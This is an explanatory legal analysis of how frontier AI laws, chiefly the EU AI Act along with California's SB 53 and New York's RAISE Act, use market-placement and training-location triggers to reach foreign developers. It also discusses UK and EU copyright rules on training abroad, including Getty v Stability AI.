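# Why market-placement triggers give frontier AI laws reach over foreign developers

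## What a law can attach to, and why the developer's location matters

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Typical duties are to write a safety plan, test models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each law has to specify which developers it binds.

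That is harder for AI than for most industries. Only a few countries have companies that can train such models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so a legislature may be very concerned about a model whose developer has never been present in its territory. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. New York's law refers to development, deployment and operation in the state, while SB 53 names no territorial link.

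### Where a model's life takes place

A fictional company incorporated in Singapore trains a model in the United Arab Emirates using 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that make up training compute. It earns $2 billion a year and sells access to the model online. California and New York set the compute threshold for a "frontier developer" at 10^26 FLOP, and the company used three times that amount.

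The company needs compute before it can train a model, and it can either buy chips or rent compute from a cloud provider. Several states may already be involved at this stage. For example, an American firm may have designed the chips and an Emirati firm may own the data center, while the customer paying for both is in Singapore.

Training is easier to tie to a place than any other step in the model's life. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 87 days for a run of this size. During that time the work happens in a large building that uses a great deal of electricity, and an inspector could in principle visit it. But engineers in Singapore can start, monitor and stop a run in another country. A developer can also split a run between data centres in two countries, so that the model has no single training location.

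Testing is easier to relocate, since contractors in London can probe the model over the internet while it is hosted on a server in the Gulf.

The next activity a law can attach to is internal deployment, the developer's use of the model in its own work before (or without) offering it to anyone else. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers a foreign provider that builds a highly capable system outside the EU, uses it there to speed up its own AI research, and shares the results with staff inside the EU, who put them to use. The system itself stays abroad, and no customer uses it. Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers and deployers of AI systems in third countries where the system's output "is used in the Union", so whether the Act applies here depends on whether "output" includes the output of internal systems.

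The last step is release. The Singapore company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and sells access to the model. A customer in Lyon sends text to a machine in the Emirates and gets text back, but the model never enters France. Other developers publish their weights, so copies end up wherever people download them.

"The developer's location" can therefore mean where the company is incorporated, where its staff work, where its machines run or where its customers live. For the Singapore company these are different countries, so a law has to specify which one counts.

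### The link and the timing

A law's connecting factor is the fact that brings a person under it. Possible connecting factors include training a model in the territory, incorporating there and offering the model there. This is separate from the duty stage, which is the point in the model's life when the developer must perform a duty, whether before training, during it, at release or afterwards.

The two vary independently, as the hypothetical duties in the table show. People often confuse them, partly because a phrase like "regulating training" could refer to either.

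| | Duty falls before or during training | Duty falls at or after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Law applies because the developer offers the model in the territory** | Assess the model's risks before the training run, wherever the run takes place | Report serious incidents to the regulator |
| **Law applies because the developer trains the model in the territory** | Notify the regulator before the run begins | Publish a safety report on release, in whatever country the release happens |

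So a law can bind the Singapore company because it sells to people in the territory, and still require it to have assessed the risks before the run in the Emirates began. But when the assessment is due, the company has sold nothing and the law does not yet apply to it. The duty therefore works as a condition on later sales. A developer that expects to enter the market must comply in advance, and one that decides to enter only after the run has begun has already missed the deadline. A legislature that writes such a rule should provide for developers that decide late.

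The same arrangement exists outside AI. EU cosmetics law restricts animal testing, which a manufacturer does before the product goes on sale. Marzal (2023), in *The Territorial Reach of European Union Law*, recounts that the EU's Court of Justice read the reach of those restrictions broadly because their purpose is to protect animals.

Two laws against the same wrong can use different connecting factors. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes this difference in American securities fraud law. The main federal provision depends on whether the securities were bought or sold in the United States, wherever the fraudster was, while California's own statute depends on whether the fraudulent conduct took place in California, even if the sale happened elsewhere. For AI models, this is roughly the choice between "offered here" and "trained here".

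### What entitles a state to regulate a company abroad

A state needs some ground for regulating people outside its borders. The test in customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, is not demanding. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a state may regulate anything with which it has a "genuine connection". The phrase comes from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the field. Such a connection has six traditional bases, of which territory, nationality and effects matter most for AI developers.

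Territorial jurisdiction allows a state to regulate what happens within its borders, whoever does it. The Emirates can regulate the Singapore company's training run because the run happens on Emirati territory.

Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, forbids businesses organised under American law from bribing foreign officials. Singapore could likewise regulate what its company does in an Emirati data centre.

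The effects basis covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, and competition law is the standard example. In *Intel* (2017), discussed in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*, the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to foreign conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A state might similarly argue that it can regulate a foreign model that criminals could use to attack its hospitals, even if nobody in the country ever bought access. This argument is open to doubt because the harm depends on what third parties later do with the model, so at the time of training it is much less foreseeable and immediate than a cartel's effect on prices.

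The remaining bases are harm to a state's nationals, threats to its security, and offences such as piracy that any state may punish. The security basis covers conduct directed against the state or its fundamental interests, and a company that trains a commercial model is not normally acting against either.

Writers disagree about how freely states may use these powers. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, reports the traditional view that states may act beyond their borders only in exceptional circumstances, whereas Transnational Litigation Blog treats extraterritorial regulation as common and mostly lawful. State practice seems to favour the second view. Europeans protested for decades that American antitrust law broke international law by relying on effects, but the EU's own court later adopted an effects test.

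Singapore, the Emirates and every state where the company has customers may therefore all have a valid claim to regulate the same training run, and customary international law has no rule for ranking these claims.

Domestic law tends to impose the tighter limits. American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, and in *Abitron* (2023) the Supreme Court held 5–4 that, without such an indication, the relevant conduct must occur in the United States. Courts interpret state statutes under each state's own rules. An American legislature that wants to govern training in the Emirates would therefore be safer saying so in the statute.

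All of this concerns the power to write rules. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make rules effective by investigation, fines, seizure or blocking, follows different rules. A European regulator could have a valid rule about the Singapore company but no authority to send officials into its data centre.

### Territorial extension

A law that applies to a company because it sells in Europe, but governs what the company did in the Gulf, is hard to classify as either territorial or extraterritorial. *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (Scott, 2014) uses the term "territorial extension" for laws like this, which apply because of a link with the territory but govern conduct outside it. A properly extraterritorial law would apply without such a link. Scott found that the EU enacts properly extraterritorial laws extremely rarely, but routinely uses territorial extension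 to gain "regulatory traction" over activities abroad.

The best-known example is a dispute over an EU directive that made airlines account for the greenhouse gases of every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, including emissions over other countries and the high seas. The directive therefore covered the whole of a flight from Singapore to Frankfurt, even though the plane burned nearly all of its fuel outside Europe. The Air Transport Association of America challenged the directive, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 2011. The Court reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is physically in the territory of a member state and so comes under what it called the EU's "unlimited jurisdiction".

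The case of the landing flight resembles that of a developer that trains a model abroad and then sells it in Europe, because in both the link with the territory arises after most of the conduct that the law governs. But the Court relied on the aircraft's physical presence, and a model that customers use over the internet does not physically arrive in Europe as an aircraft does. A lawyer defending such an AI rule would have to argue that the sale itself happens in Europe, or else rely on the model's effects there.

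Scholars disagree about how much comfort a state should take from the word "territorial". Ryngaert (2014), in *Whither Territoriality*, describes the EU as relying on territory only "nominally" when it sets conditions for the entry of foreign goods and services. Scott was more cautious about newer kinds of link. In *The New EU "Extraterritoriality"* (2014), she observed that new triggers for EU law had joined the established ones (conduct, nationality and presence), notably in financial regulation, and that it was unclear whether the new ones fitted the territorial principle. She added that such legislation usually includes "safety valves" to keep the EU from overreaching.

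Scott also thought that the EU uses territorial extension, acting alone, mostly to push other countries, or the world as a whole, to deal with problems that cross borders, rather than to export its own norms. One could accept her account of how the technique works without accepting this claim about motive.

### Three bare rules

The possible laws can be simplified to three rules: "trained here", "incorporated here" and "offered here". Whether each one covers the Singapore company depends on which state has the rule.

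| Rule | If the Emirates adopt it | If Singapore adopts it | If a state adopts it where the company only has customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained here" | Catches the company | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Incorporated here" | Misses it | Catches the company | Misses it |
| "Offered here" | Catches it only if it sells there | Catches it only if it sells there | Catches the company |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses much the same three places to judge how widely an EU regulation applies: where a firm sells, where it produces and where it is registered. The Brussels effect is that companies tend to follow EU rules worldwide for the sake of the EU market. Of the three rules, only "offered here" lets France, Japan or Brazil apply its law to the Singapore company.

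The company could easily change where it trains, however. If it moved its next run to a rented data centre in Texas, an American "trained here" rule would apply even though the company is foreign, and the Emirati rule would no longer apply. To escape an "offered here" rule, it would have to turn customers away and give up the revenue from them.

The phrase "offered here" also needs careful definition. An online seller may take orders from anywhere without targeting any country, so the legislature has to decide whether one subscriber in Lyon is enough for the law to apply. EU law uses the term "placing on the market" for the first commercial supply of a product or model in the Union, whether paid or free.

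A fourth possible rule, "has a branch here", can reach further than one would expect. The EU data protection law in *Google Spain* (2014) covered processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state. Google's Spanish subsidiary only promoted and sold advertising space, yet the Court of Justice held that this brought the American parent's search engine under the law. Marzal points out that the Court inferred the law's broad territorial scope from its aim, the effective protection of individuals. One sales office in Madrid could likewise bring the Singapore company under a rule with that wording, but the rule would not cover the company if it sold only through a website.

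### The claim to test

A market trigger is a connecting factor based on offering or supplying a model in the territory, and a training-location trigger is one based on training a model there. According to a common and attractive argument, market triggers reach foreign developers, while training-location triggers cannot unless the state controls compute (the chips, data centres or cloud services on which developers train), and this is why legislators prefer market triggers.

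The argument about reach depends on what "foreign" means. A US law triggered by training location covers a Singapore company that trains in Texas. By definition, it misses developers that train abroad, so the argument has to be about them. The open questions are whether control of compute can close that gap, whether a market trigger reaches these developers in practice as well as in law, and how it applies to a developer that uses its best model internally and sells nothing.

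A market-placement trigger can reach foreign developers even if legislators did not choose it for that reason. They may simply have copied earlier EU product legislation on machinery and low-voltage equipment, whose scope depends on trade rather than where a company is established, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains in a comparison with the Cyber Resilience Act. However, the same post traces the AI Act's reach to the protection of fundamental rights, as in data protection, so copying product legislation would not fully explain it. Marzal reads the territorial scope of EU law partly as a statement of which relationships the EU regards as its own concern. His evidence includes *Google v CNIL* (2019), where the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could require a search engine to remove links worldwide, but found that EU legislators had not meant to go beyond the Union. On that reading, a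 legislature might choose a market trigger because it cares about the people in its market, without particularly considering developers abroad.

Some of these explanations predict different laws. If lawmakers choose market triggers to reach foreign developers, the triggers should appeal most to places with few frontier developers of their own. A place like California, which has several, should need one much less.

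## The EU AI Act and placing a model on the Union market

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has the clearest market trigger of the frontier AI laws. It regulates AI systems such as recruitment software and chatbots, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own systems. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine providers under it since 2 August 2026.

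Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Singapore company's model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold.

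The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, is the most detailed guide to the chapter. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that follows a different reading risks having to defend it in court.

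### Who counts as a provider

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, whether they are based there or in a third country. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Because a provider must meet both conditions, a company that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory is not a provider, and neither is a contractor that trains a model for a client to sell.

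Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act defines placing a model on the market as the first "making available" of that model in the Union, and Article 3(10) defines "making available" as commercial supply.

These definitions do not include the place of training, so the Singapore company gains nothing by training in the Emirates rather than in Spain. Conversely, a French company that trained in France but supplied only customers in Asia would seem to escape the duties on models, although a rule based on the place of training or incorporation would cover it.

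The definitions contain no minimum number of customers either. One subscriber in Lyon could be enough if the company supplied the model on the Union market. On that question, the Commission refers to its general Blue Guide to EU product law, under which it matters whether an online seller directs its offer at customers in the Union. A subscriber who got around a block on European sign-ups would probably not count. A page with prices in euros and a list of member states would make it hard for the company to deny that it was selling in the Union.

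Recital 97 of the Act lists several ways of placing a model on the market, including software libraries, downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. The inclusion of APIs answers the objection that the Singapore company supplies a service in the Gulf and no model in Europe because its model never leaves its servers. Recitals guide the courts in interpreting an EU law but cannot create duties of their own.

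Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it places its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years after the model is placed on the market, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

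Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission does not accept licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate licence for products with many users. It also denies the exemption to providers that charge for access, or that host the model only on their own website and show advertisements there. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so the Singapore company would need a representative even if it released its weights for free.

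The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing any of these provisions. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and came into force on 27 July. Its changes to Article 2 concern product safety and personal data, and its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies. It left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including every article that imposes duties on model providers. It amended Article 56 to remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision to most AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group.

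### Does output used in the Union bring in model developers?

Article 2(1)(c) could give the Act much wider reach than the market-placement rule, because it applies to foreign providers and deployers (people or bodies that use an AI system in their work) when the system's output is used in the Union, even if nobody sold the system there. Recital 22 gives the example of a European firm that contracts work out to a company abroad, which does the work with a high-risk AI system.

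As worded, this rule does not extend to models. If it did, the Singapore company would come under the Act as soon as someone in the Union used a text that its model had written. Article 2(1)(a) names AI systems and general-purpose models separately, whereas Article 2(1)(c) names only systems, so the drafters probably left models out deliberately. The Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface.

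The company could still come under Article 2(1)(c) because its chatbot is a system. Suppose a consultancy in Singapore uses the chatbot to write reports for a client in Lyon. The company may then be the provider of a system whose output people use in the Union, and would have whatever duties the Act attaches to that kind of system. It would not have to notify the Commission of a training run or assess systemic risks, because those duties apply to providers of models.

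Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. But the recital appears to concern systems supplied in the Union, so it may not apply to this example, where only the reports arrive there.

### The Commission's list

The European Commission gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. A developer does so when it first makes the model available in the Union:

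- in a software library or package
- through an API
- in a public repository for download
- as a physical copy
- through a cloud computing service
- by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure
- inside a chatbot on a website
- inside a mobile app from an app store
- in internal processes on which a product or service for outsiders depends, or which affect people's rights in the Union

All but the last of these put the model, or access to it, in the hands of someone outside the company. The last covers internal processes, where nobody outside receives anything, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires "supply". Its wording is also loose, because "in the Union" most naturally applies only to the people whose rights are affected. Read literally, the example would therefore include a developer that uses its model to serve customers only in Asia. The Commission can hardly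 have meant that, since every other item on the list depends on the Union market.

The example appears to come from recital 97, which exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds a third condition from the same recital, that the model must not be a model with systemic risk. The Singapore company's model, at thirty times the threshold, could not normally meet that condition. It is doubtful whether a recital can bring under the Act a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that for models, Article 2(1)(a) refers only to "placing on the market" and not to "putting into service".

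### Three supply routes

A model often reaches its users inside another company's product. The European Commission therefore distinguishes between a developer that builds its own system, one that supplies a customer in the Union, and one that supplies a customer outside the Union who then sells into the Union.

In the simplest case, the Singapore company puts its model into its own chatbot and opens the chatbot to Europeans. It has then placed the model on the Union market and must meet the duties on models in addition to any duties on the chatbot.

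Now suppose the Singapore company licenses the model to a software firm in Milan that wants to build a tool for lawyers. The company places the model on the market when the Milan firm first receives it, which may be long before the tool is ready. The company is the provider of the model, and the Milan firm may become the provider of the finished system.

The third route is through another company's product. The Singapore company licenses its model to a firm in São Paulo, which builds a tutoring app and sells it in Portugal. The Singapore company has had no dealings with anyone in the Union. The Commission nevertheless considers the model placed on the Union market once the app goes on sale there, and treats the Singapore company as its provider. It reasons that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act.

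This rule is much wider than "offered here" suggests, because another company's decision can bring the developer under the law. The Singapore company is also supposed to appoint a representative before the model is placed on the market, but it may not learn about the Portuguese launch until afterwards.

A developer can avoid this if it rules out the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of systems meant for that market. If the Singapore company has done so and the São Paulo firm sells the app in Portugal anyway, the Commission treats the São Paulo firm as the provider of the model. The Commission does not prescribe a form for the exclusion, but the developer must state it, and a licence clause seems the obvious way to do so.

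The rule is sensible from the developer's point of view, but its legal basis is weak. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the São Paulo firm did neither because it licensed a finished model. The Commission cites the definition of making available, which refers to supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". That definition supports excusing the Singapore company, which did not supply the model for that market, but it does not explain how the São Paulo firm meets the development requirement in the definition of provider.

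The São Paulo firm would also struggle to comply. It would have to document a training run it never saw and assess the risks of a model whose weights it may not hold. Without the Singapore company's help, it probably could not do either, and its only lawful choice would be to keep the app out of Portugal. The rule would then work more like a bar on the model than a transfer of duties.

A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Singapore company's model that would be 10^26 FLOP, which very few customers could afford. If the customer neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times less. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore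 makes its customers more likely to become providers. The modifier only has to document its changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it must also notify the Commission of the new model.

### How the duties reach back into training

Several of a provider's duties concern work done long before release. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after "it becomes known" that it will. The Commission reasons that developers can estimate the total in advance because they allocate their compute before a large run. It expects them to do so before training starts and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold.

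Suppose the Singapore company books its 100,000 chips on 1 February, starts the run on 1 March and plans to open its API to Europeans on 1 September. It knows on 1 February that it will pass the threshold, so the notification is due by 15 February. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would reach 10^25 after 250,000 seconds, on the third day of an 87-day run. That is more than two weeks after the notification deadline and about six months before the API opens to Europeans.

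The provider must state the estimated compute in the notification and explain how it calculated the figure. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, which makes no difference to a run of this size but could matter for one near the threshold. The provider must count the compute it used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data it later discarded. It may leave out compute used for testing.

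The duties on systemic risk also start before a model is placed on the market. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and to include whatever the provider later does to the model. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout this lifecycle, with more thorough checks before important decisions. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate the model, particularly before first placing it on the market.

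Article 55 requires the provider to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. For the Singapore company, this means that EU law affects who can enter a building in the Emirates. The technical documentation must describe the training process, data, compute and energy consumption. The copyright policy must also cover the model's whole lifecycle, which has led to a separate dispute about training abroad. These duties are all examples of territorial extension in Scott's sense.

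EU legislators used the same technique in the Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits placing on the market AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition applies if generating such images is the system's purpose, or if its design or training makes them a reasonably foreseeable result and the provider has not added adequate safeguards. According to a recital, the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability. How a provider trained a system can therefore make its release unlawful, although the training itself is not prohibited.

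The Act's chapter on models does not require developers to get permission before training. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or to recall the model from the Union market, but the chapter does not give the Commission power to stop a training run in the Emirates.

### What binds a developer before its first release?

On 15 February, when the notification is due, the Singapore company has placed nothing on the Union market, so it does not yet meet the definition of a provider. Article 52(1) imposes the duty to notify on providers. Two other provisions suggest that the Act does not apply yet. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity in the same period from the Act's scope.

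One answer is that the company has no obligations until 1 September. Apollo Research takes a similar view in one version of its analysis of Article 2(8), which places pre-training and post-training outside the Act's scope if they precede any deployment, including internal deployment. In another version, Apollo Research writes only that activities such as experimentation and planning do not "per se" trigger the Act. The difference matters because an activity that does not trigger a law can still come under it once something else triggers it.

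The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would still have a use under this no-duty reading, though the usual objection would be that the reading makes them pointless. A provider might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then continue to train it, and a duty to notify in advance would make sense in that case. Recital 112 is harder to reconcile with the reading. It notes that developers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, and that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate a model's placement on the market, which a notification due only after placement could not do.

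The European Commission relies on the developer's intention instead. If a company was training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 "with a view to placing" it on the market, the Commission expected the company to notify it within two weeks. A separate Commission FAQ also refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". If the Commission is right, the Singapore company's plan for September is enough to make the February deadline binding.

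The Act's wording gives this intention reading mixed support. Article 3(3) does not mention plans. The articles on testing AI systems refer to "providers or prospective providers", and the European Union kept that phrase when it rewrote them in the Omnibus. Legislators therefore had a term for a developer that has not released anything, and they did not use it in Article 52. But Article 54 requires "providers" to appoint a representative before placing a model on the market, so the Act sometimes uses the word for a company that is about to become one. The reading also has a practical weakness, because a developer can put off committing to a European launch until training is over.

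The early duties could also be treated as conditions on release, like the hypothetical risk assessment discussed earlier. The Singapore company would then be in breach from its first day in Europe if it had not given notice of the run and assessed the risks. This reading fits the definition of provider and still gives the company a reason to act early. It also agrees with the Commission's view that the relevant duties apply to the provider of a model with systemic risk as soon as the model meets the condition for that class. For this company, that would be no later than the third day of the run.

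| | Developer plans a European release from the start | Developer decides on Europe after training | Developer never supplies the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No duty before release** | Owes nothing until release | Owes nothing until release | Owes nothing |
| **Intention is enough** | Must notify before the run | Must notify once it has a plan | Owes nothing |
| **Condition on release** | Is in breach at release if it did not notify on time | Is in breach at release, unless the Commission excuses it | Owes nothing |

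The condition reading seems to fit the text best, but it is harsh on developers that decide late to enter the EU market. The Commission offered some leniency when the duties began. It does not require providers to retrain models released before August 2025 where that is impossible, and it promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not yet released a model with systemic risk. Those assurances concern the transition, so a developer that decided to enter the EU market in 2028 could not rely on them. In practice, the Commission would probably accept a prompt notification and whatever records the company had kept.

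If a developer does release its model in Europe, it makes little difference whether the duty to notify arose from its intention to release or was a condition of release. The distinction matters more if the developer changes its plans. Suppose the Singapore company fails to notify in February and then cancels its European launch in June. If intention is enough to create the duty, the company broke EU law in February, and cancelling the launch does not undo that. If notification is only a condition of release, the company never broke EU law.

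## Two copyright rules on training abroad

Developers usually have to copy text or images to train a model on them, and copyright law lets the owners of those works control copying. British copyright law makes a developer liable for this copying only if it took place in the United Kingdom. But the AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market to have a copyright policy, wherever the training happened.

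### Getty's claim about training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, faced the British rule in the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Getty had accused Stability AI of scraping 12 million images from Getty's website to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defendant, Stability AI Ltd, is a British company, so the foreign element was the training rather than the developer.

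Each country grants its own copyright, which covers only what people do in that country. Section 16 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a copyright owner exclusive rights over copying and certain other acts "in the United Kingdom". Someone who copies a photograph in Oregon may infringe its American copyright but not its British one.

Stability did not deny copying Getty's images during training, but argued that none of the copying took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how Getty tried to prove otherwise. Some of Stability's employees and contractors worked in the UK, and it was quite possible that they had copied images there. But the training process was complex, Stability had kept limited records, and Getty did not properly follow up new leads from the documents that Stability disclosed. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses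 testified that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK and that nobody would have needed to download the training data onto British machines. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith formally dismissed the abandoned claim in a further High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She wanted the order to record that Getty had fought the claim as far as closing submissions and then abandoned it, so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on it. The courts have therefore still not decided whether training a model in the UK on protected works without a licence infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) predicts that the question will stay open until someone brings a case about training that clearly took place in the UK, or Parliament acts. Getty has also sued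 Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place.

Any rule based on where training happens has a practical weakness, because the developer knows the location and an outsider may not. Getty had to rely on its opponent's records and witnesses to establish where Stable Diffusion was trained, whereas it could easily have shown that people in Britain were able to use the model. A regulator with inspection powers would be better placed, but only within its own territory.

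### Bringing the model into the country

Getty's remaining copyright claim did not depend on where the training took place. British law also prohibits secondary infringement, which means dealing in unlawful copies, even if someone else made them. The typical case is a trader who imports pirated CDs.

Chambers sets out the provisions that Getty relied on. Section 22 of the 1988 Act prohibits importing an "article" into the UK if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". Section 23 does the same for possessing such an article in the course of business or dealing in it. Under section 27(3), an article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. For example, a trader may not import CDs pressed abroad without permission, even if pressing them was lawful there, because pressing them in the UK would have infringed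 copyright.

Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) explains that Getty argued Stability would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had made Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK. The argument also made Stability's evidence about foreign servers irrelevant. This is territorial extension in Scott's sense, because an import triggers the law but the article's legality depends on how it was made abroad.

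The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Training adjusts the weights in response to the images, but the weights do not store the images, as Getty accepted. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". In Sidley (2025)'s summary, a developer that uses infringing copies to make something new does not turn the new thing into an infringing copy.

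Getty did win part of a trade mark claim, because its watermark appeared on some images Stable Diffusion generated. That claim concerned use of the marks in the UK, so training the model abroad did not defeat it.

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright claim. She allowed all its proposed grounds without deciding whether each was strong enough. The appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". According to Burges Salmon, a key issue is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Getty can point out that section 27(3) refers to the *making* of the article, and making Stable Diffusion did involve copying. Stability can answer that the section defines a kind of copy, so it doesn't cover an article that contains no copy.

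Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) expected no decision before 2027. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to the "current appeal" on 23 November.

If Getty wins, British copyright law will have something close to a market trigger for models. A developer that trained abroad could infringe by bringing its model into the UK if the same training would have infringed there. A court would then have to decide whether it would have, a question Getty's abandoned claim left open. According to Lewis Silkin, the British government has concluded that several stages of developing a model are likely to infringe if done in the UK without permission.

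The Singapore company could still defend itself by arguing that it imports nothing, because its weights stay in the Emirates and British customers only exchange text with them. Getty, however, argued that offering Stable Diffusion to British users amounted to importing it. The EU's legislators addressed a similar problem in recital 97 of the AI Act by listing APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, but the 1988 Act has no equivalent.

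If Getty loses, a developer can do all the copying abroad, avoid British copyright claims over training, and still sell the model in Britain. Lewis Silkin notes that major developers already tend to train in other countries, which may have more permissive copyright laws. Access to chips and electricity probably matters more to that choice than copyright does.

### The copyright policy in the AI Act

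Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider to adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. A newspaper can do this with a notice on its website that a web crawler can read.

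Recital 106 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, states that providers that place a model on the Union market should comply with this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. The stated reason is "to ensure a level playing field", so that no company gains an advantage in the EU by following weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

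The recital is meant to stop regulatory arbitrage, in which a company carries out a regulated activity where the rules are lax and sells the result where they are strict. Suppose a newspaper in Lyon has opted out. A French developer that trains in Marseille must leave out the newspaper's articles or pay for a licence. The Singapore company copies the same articles onto its servers in the Emirates and, if the law there allows this, pays nothing. Both companies sell their models in Lyon, but the French one has a smaller dataset or higher costs.

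The French developer could remove this disadvantage by training in the Emirates too. The recital therefore concerns European companies that might train elsewhere as much as foreign ones. A rule that covered only foreign developers would not stop a company like Stability from training a model abroad and selling it at home.

### Can a recital extend copyright law?

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has argued that recital 106 cannot do this. He makes two objections in a 2024 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*.

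The first argument starts from the rule that recitals cannot create duties. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention where training takes place, so in Quintais's view the recital goes beyond explaining the article and widens the duty's territorial scope, which legislators should have done in the article itself.

Quintais's other objection is that copyright is territorial in the EU too. Under the Rome II Regulation, the law of the country for which the owner claims protection governs an infringement claim. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, also describes the starting position as being that the copyright law of the place where training happened governs it. Emirati law would therefore govern the Singapore company's copying in the Emirates. Selling the model later in Lyon involves no further text and data mining, so the company does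 not breach Article 4 of the directive. Quintais finds it odd to penalise a provider for disregarding EU copyright law when it has respected the copyright law that applied to it.

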